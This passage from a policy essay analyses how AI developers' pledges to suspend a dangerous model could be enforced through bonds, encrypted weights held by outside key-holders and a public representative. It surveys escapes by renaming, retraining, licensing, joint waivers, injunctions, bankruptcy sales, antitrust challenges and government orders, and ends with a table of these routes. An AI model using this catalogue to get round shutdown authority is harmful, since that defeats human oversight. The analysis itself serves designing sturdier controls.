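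Such a clause can be expensive, because developers often train their cheaper models on the outputs of their best one. If those descendants bring A another $10 billion a year, a six-month suspension costs it $15 billion instead of $10 billion, and the minimum bond rises from $16 billion to $26 billion. A reasonable compromise would let each descendant return to service once it passes the danger test.

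A rule that covers a model's descendants doesn't cover a model that A has trained from scratch. To cover that too, the pledge could require every model A runs to pass the same test. If A has 20 safe models and the test has a 5% false-alarm rate, there is a 64% chance that at least one of them fails. If A has to stop a model only after it also fails a second, independent test with the same false-alarm rate, the chance of stopping at least one safe model is about 5%.

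A can also leave the model unchanged and let somebody else run it. A promise by one company does not normally bind its parent or subsidiaries, so the parent should also sign and promise to make the whole group comply. Licensees need a matching duty in their own contracts. A clause that applies only when A is sold would not cover deals like Google's with the chatbot company Character.AI in August 2024. Google hired the founders and licensed the technology for a reported $2.7 billion, without buying the company. If A sells the weights outright, the contract can require the buyer to sign the pledge and replace the bond before the sale.

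All of this lowers what A can charge, because a licensee will pay less for a model that an outsider can switch off. A licensee that signed before the pledge may also demand compensation for accepting the new term. If the holder controls the only key to the weights, then affiliates, licensees and buyers all need its permission, whatever they have signed. But the holder needs a contractual right to refuse a new owner, because otherwise a buyer could demand the key.

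### When both developers want to resume

A month into the suspension, A and B could together earn nearly $17 billion by restarting. If their contract is only with each other, they can agree to cancel it, much as Schelling's house buyer could buy his way out of his bet. Cancelling is not a breach, so they forfeit nothing, and the holder has to return the key because its authority came from the same contract.

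A clause forbidding amendments does not help much. In a 1919 New York case, Judge Benjamin Cardozo wrote that such a clause "may be changed like any other." Someone other than the two parties must have a right that the parties cannot take away.

American and English law both let two developers give an outsider the right to enforce their pledge and block changes to it. Under the Restatement, a summary of US contract law, someone the parties intended to benefit can enforce a promise, and the contract can forbid changes without that person's consent. Without such a clause, the developers can usually change the promise until the outsider relies on it, sues on it or accepts it at their request. England's Contracts (Rights of Third Parties) Act 1999 has similar rules, but the contract must identify the outsider by name, class or description. Courts often treat the general public as only an incidental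 beneficiary, with no right to sue, so the pledge should name a public representative, such as an existing charity or agency that neither developer controls.

The representative loses no money when A restarts, so ordinary damages might be close to nothing. The contract should also let the representative ask a court to order A to stop.

A serious argument against making a pledge too hard to change is that the suspension could cause obvious harm and nobody would be able to lift it. The danger finding may turn out to be wrong. The older model that replaces the suspended one may be easier for criminals to misuse. Or hackers may attack hospitals with a third developer's model while A's suspended model is the best available tool for finding the flaws they exploit.

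The table compares four rules for ending a six-month suspension early. In the mistaken case, the error is discovered on day 30, and the representative takes 14 days to decide. In the justified case, A and B want to resume from the first day.

| Who can end the suspension early | When a mistaken suspension ends | Lost sales for A and B | How long a justified suspension lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B together | Day 30 | $3.3 billion | No minimum |
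| A and B, after 60 days' notice | Day 60 | $6.6 billion | 60 days |
| A and B, with the representative's consent | Day 44 | $4.8 billion | 180 days, if the representative refuses |
| Nobody | Day 180 | $20 billion | 180 days |

Delay alone works badly, because A and B would give notice on the first day of every suspension as a precaution. Outside consent does better in both cases if the representative is honest and available. When two bad tests leave a 13% chance that the finding is wrong, the consent rule saves A and B an average of about $2 billion per suspension compared with a rule that nobody can change. That gives them a good reason to accept a representative, but they could also offer it a lot of money. One percent of $20 billion is $200 million, so the representative should publish its reasons and be unable to accept anything from either developer.

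A long delay is still useful as a fallback. If the representative closes down or refuses every request, A and B could end the whole pledge after a year's public notice. They would not be bound forever, and they could not use the notice to cut short a six-month suspension that had already begun, because the suspension would end first.

### Injunctions and force majeure

A can ask a court to forbid the holder to act while the two sides argue about the danger finding. In US federal courts, a judge can issue a temporary restraining order without hearing the other side. It normally lasts up to 14 days, and the judge can extend it once for the same period. Fourteen days of sales are worth about $770 million to A. For a longer injunction, A would generally have to show that it was likely to win, that it would otherwise suffer irreparable harm, meaning harm that money could not repair, and that the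 balance of hardship and the public interest favored it. Permanent loss of customers might count as irreparable harm, but the holder would reply that A had agreed to this in its pledge.

A can ask a court for an injunction to block a stop order. If A instead operates under a permission that expires, it needs the judge to make the holder sign a renewal, and judges are usually more reluctant to order a positive act before a trial. A's customers might also sue, quietly encouraged by A. A can reduce that risk by writing the possibility of suspension into their contracts, though some customers will then ask for a discount or choose another supplier.

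The parties can send urgent disputes to an arbitrator who must rule within 48 hours. They can also remove the profit from delay by making A pay the public fund $55 million for each day of service it gains from an injunction that a court later finds unjustified. Without this term, a judge may still order some compensation for a wrongful injunction, but the amount depends on the other side's loss, and the holder loses very little.

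Force majeure clauses excuse a party when something outside its control, such as a flood or a war, prevents it from performing. Courts tend to read them narrowly and rarely accept financial loss as an excuse. A flood might stop A from delivering its logs on time, but it would be very unlikely to force A to keep a model running. The contract can exclude the duty to stop from the clause and allow short extensions for paperwork. It needs to address government orders separately, because standard clauses often list them as an excuse.

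### What bankruptcy can undo

A six-month suspension might bankrupt a developer with large fixed bills for computing. When a company files for bankruptcy in the United States, an automatic stay stops most creditors from collecting debts or taking control of its property. If the bond is a letter of credit, the bank that issued it can generally still pay, because the bank itself owes the money. But a holder of pledged shares would normally need the court's permission to sell them.

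The stay also affects shutdown authority, because a private holder that sends a stop order after the filing might be exercising control over A's property, which the stay forbids. In *City of Chicago v. Fulton* (2021), the Supreme Court held that the city did not breach this part of the stay merely by keeping property it already had. The case was about impounded cars, but it suggests that a holder who declines to sign a new permission is in a stronger position than one who orders a stop. The bankrupt company could still ask the court to make the holder hand over the key. The stay does not prevent government agencies from enforcing safety rules, though they generally can't collect fines.

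Bankruptcy courts generally won't enforce contract terms that take effect only because a company becomes insolvent or files for bankruptcy, so A and B can't rely on an agreement that the key passes to the holder if A becomes insolvent. The holder should have the key from the start, and the trigger should be something other than insolvency, such as a failed danger test or a missing log.

A bankrupt company can also reject a contract that both sides still have to perform, leaving the other side with a damages claim that may pay only a few cents on the dollar. The Supreme Court ruled in 2019 that rejection counts as a breach and does not revoke rights the company has already granted. A key the holder already has would therefore probably survive bankruptcy better than a promise to stop.

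The final danger is a bankruptcy sale, in which a court can let a buyer take assets free of other people's interests in them. In 2003 the appeals court that covers Delaware confirmed that American Airlines had bought the bankrupt airline TWA's assets free of discrimination claims by TWA's staff and of travel vouchers owed to some flight attendants under an earlier settlement. A buyer could likewise ask to take A's weights free of A's pledge.

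### The sale of Character.AI

Character.AI, whose chatbots play fictional characters for about 12 million monthly users, filed for bankruptcy in Delaware on 12 October 2026. It had not pledged to suspend anything, but a chatbot had assured users who asked that it would not share their conversations without permission. The company's written policy was "ambiguous" and suggested that it could sell some conversations, according to a Justice Department filing that Smalley (2026) describes in *DOJ raises privacy concerns over potential sale of Character.AI chats*.

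In its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026), the company proposed to sell its assets free of all claims and interests "to the fullest extent authorized" by bankruptcy law. Thirty-nine states and the District of Columbia set nine conditions for any buyer of the platform and its data. Rijo (2026) found in *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions* that the standard contract for bidders included none of them.

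Character.AI then signed a contract with Smirks and Pangs Acquisition on 16 November. Its promises in that contract about user consent, age checks and minors lapsed when the sale closed, according to *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent* (Rijo, 2026). The buyer accepted no privacy or safety rules for the period after the sale. It also required a court order that protected it from claims over past chats and imposed no duties it had not agreed to.

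Character.AI named a buyer that had existed for one day as the opening bidder. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data*, reports that the judge made Character.AI reveal who was behind the buyer, an investment firm called Octave Advisors. A new shell company has no reputation to lose and may have no assets beyond what it buys, so its signature on a suspension pledge would give little assurance without a new bond.

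Outsiders did have some influence. *Keeping Kids Safe* (Nguyen, 2026) reports that, at the states' urging, the court ordered the appointment of an independent privacy ombudsman to review any sale. The states also asked the judge to exclude certain sensitive data and the models trained on it. Smirks and Pangs won the auction with a bid of more than $32 million, up from $10 million in November. *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) states that the accounts and data of users under 18 will not transfer, and that the buyer is committed to high safety and privacy standards. Users may have no way to enforce that commitment unless the final contract or the court's order includes it. The court was due to consider the sale on 7 and 8 December.

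The case suggests that a pledge backed only by words may not survive bankruptcy. The managers of a bankrupt company have to raise money for creditors, and a buyer who can run the model at once will usually bid more. If A went bankrupt with four months of the suspension left, restarting immediately could bring the buyer up to $6.7 billion in sales. The bond can reverse this incentive. If A's creditors recover $16 billion when the new owner completes the suspension but lose it if the model restarts early, they have a reason to choose a buyer who will keep the model off. The forfeiture trigger must therefore cover use by any later owner.

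### When a joint suspension looks like a cartel

US antitrust law forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and courts treat a bare agreement between rivals to withhold their products as illegal almost automatically. Good motives are a weak defence. In a 1978 Supreme Court case, a national society of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The court held that the society could not justify the ban by arguing that competition itself was dangerous.

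A joint suspension is riskiest if A and B dominate the market, decide between themselves when to stop and restart, and charge more for their older models in the meantime. It is safer if each has its own contract with an evaluator, stops only a model that has failed a test, and learns nothing about the other's prices or plans. The earlier draft trigger, under which either model's failure suspends both, is riskier than two separate triggers. But if only A's model failed, separate triggers would let B keep selling, so A would lose more customers and have more reason to cheat.

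Customers who prove that an illegal agreement made them overpay can recover three times their loss. An overcharge of $1 billion on the older models would lead to $3 billion in damages, and the customers could collect all of it from either developer.

When the holder claims the bond, A can also argue that antitrust law made the pledge illegal from the start. EU law automatically voids agreements that breach its competition rules. US courts sometimes enforce a contract with an antitrust flaw, but not if the judgment would itself enforce the forbidden restraint. A judgment ordering A to stay off the market might do that.

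Amodei acknowledges that some useful coordination between developers is "legally challenging" and needs government support. Altman said that OpenAI did not need to wait for an antitrust exemption before addressing safety, ABC News reported. He is right about what OpenAI does alone, but the same may not hold for a pact between developers to withdraw products together.

Government approval could take several forms. The Justice Department can state in a letter beforehand whether it intends to challenge an arrangement, but customers could still sue. The Defense Production Act goes further by giving companies an antitrust defence for voluntary agreements that the government has approved and supervises. The government used it during the Covid-19 pandemic to let companies coordinate medical supplies. Congress could also pass an exemption for AI suspensions, or let a regulator order each developer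 to stop, which would make an agreement unnecessary. Any of these would make the pledge depend on officials who might later withdraw their support, and American approval would not bind European authorities.

### Governments that want the model running

A government may also regard an outsider's power to stop a model as a threat. In January 2026 the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, told the Pentagon to put "any lawful use" terms in its AI contracts. Anthropic refused to drop its bans on using Claude models for lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. On 3 March Hegseth designated the company a supply-chain risk, and the Pentagon then ordered Anthropic's products removed within 180 days.

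One of the Pentagon's stated reasons for the designation was fear that Anthropic might make its software stop working. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation by two votes to one. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the majority read the law to cover the risk that "any person" might manipulate a product to deny its function, even with good intentions. Anthropic said it had no back door or remote kill switch. The judges replied that the company shaped Claude's behaviour each time it trained a new version, and that the Pentagon could not rely on versions that never changed.

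This reasoning makes a suspension pledge harder to defend. If A gives five outsiders the power to stop its model, it can't say that no kill switch exists, and five more people might deny the product's function. The court did not consider such a pledge, but an official could cite its ruling against one. The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, thought the law required subversive and deceptive acts and did not cover a contractor's open enforcement of restrictions. A published pledge would be much safer under her reading.

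The litigation is unfinished. On 27 August a court in California set aside a separate designation under a different law. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) reports that on 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the Washington case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. The court had not decided by 20 November. On that date, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) predicted that the full court would agree to rehear the case, because it had reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018.

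The Pentagon's worry has some merit. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, argues that the California decision gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when a supplier of critical AI keeps control over lawful military uses. A commander who lost a planning tool during an operation would face much the same problem whether the supplier or an independent evaluator had switched it off. A could give the armed forces a separate key and a longer wind-down, or exempt their copies from the pledge. An exemption would avoid the conflict, but the state could then keep using a model that everyone else had stopped using because it was dangerous.

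A government can also order service to continue. Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records that the Pentagon required Anthropic to keep providing Claude for up to six months while barring contractors from using it, and that Anthropic pointed out the contradiction in court. Officials had also raised the possibility of using the Defense Production Act against the company. That law lets the president make companies prioritise defence orders and protects them from damages for obeying. It is uncertain how far the law could compel a developer to run a suspended model, but A might welcome such an order because A could then restart the model without losing its bond.

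The pledge should therefore forbid A from seeking such an order, require it to tell the holder about any request unless the law requires secrecy, and limit continued service to the users the order covers. If the armed forces account for 5% of the model's sales, A would make about $500 million over six months by obeying the order, compared with $10 billion from a full restart.

### A and B try the exits

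In a hypothetical case, two developers have each posted a $16 billion bond and encrypted their model's weights. Five outsiders control the keys, and a public representative must consent to any waiver. On 1 March, a finding of danger stops both models.

First, A retrains its model for a day and presents it as a new one. The holders refuse to supply a key until the model passes the danger test. On 20 March, A and B agree to resume, which would bring them about $18 billion together over the rest of the six months, but the representative says no. A then asks a judge for help. Because the old permission has expired, the judge would have to order the holders to sign a new one, and declines to do so without a full hearing.

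By June, A has run out of cash and filed for bankruptcy. One buyer offers an extra $5 billion if it can run the model immediately. A's creditors reject the offer because an early restart would cost them the $16 billion behind the bond. In July, the government orders A to serve the armed forces, and this time neither the bond nor the trigger holders can prevent it. A earns about $83 million a month from this work while its other customers wait.

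A's researchers would need none of these legal manoeuvres if they had kept an unencrypted copy.

| Escape | Forfeitable bond | Shutdown authority | Automatic terms | What else is needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New name | Closes it if the pledge identifies the weights | Closes it | Close it if the pledge identifies the weights | A digital fingerprint |
| Close successor | Closes it if the pledge covers descendants | Closes it if new weights also need a key | Close it if the pledge covers descendants | Records of how A trained each model |
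| Affiliate, licensee or buyer | Deters it if A forfeits for their use | Closes it if they need the holder's key | Bind only those who sign | Matching terms in every licence and sale |
| Joint waiver | Fails | Fails if A and B can recall the key | Fail | A public representative's consent |
| Injunction against the holder | Helps if A pays for each day gained | Expiring permission resists it; stop order fails | Help if the default is to stay off | Fast arbitration |
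| Force majeure | Closes it if the duty to stop has no such excuse | Mostly closes it | Close it if the duty to stop has no such excuse | A separate rule for government orders |
| Bankruptcy and sale | Letter of credit resists it; pledged shares may be frozen | Expiring permission probably resists it; stop order is doubtful | Fail if insolvency is the trigger | A forfeiture trigger that covers later owners, or a statute |
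| Antitrust challenge | Fails if the pledge is void | Fails if the pledge is void | Fail if the pledge is void | Separate contracts or an exemption |
| Government order to keep running | Fails, unless A sought the order | Fails if the government can compel the holder | Fail | That government's agreement |
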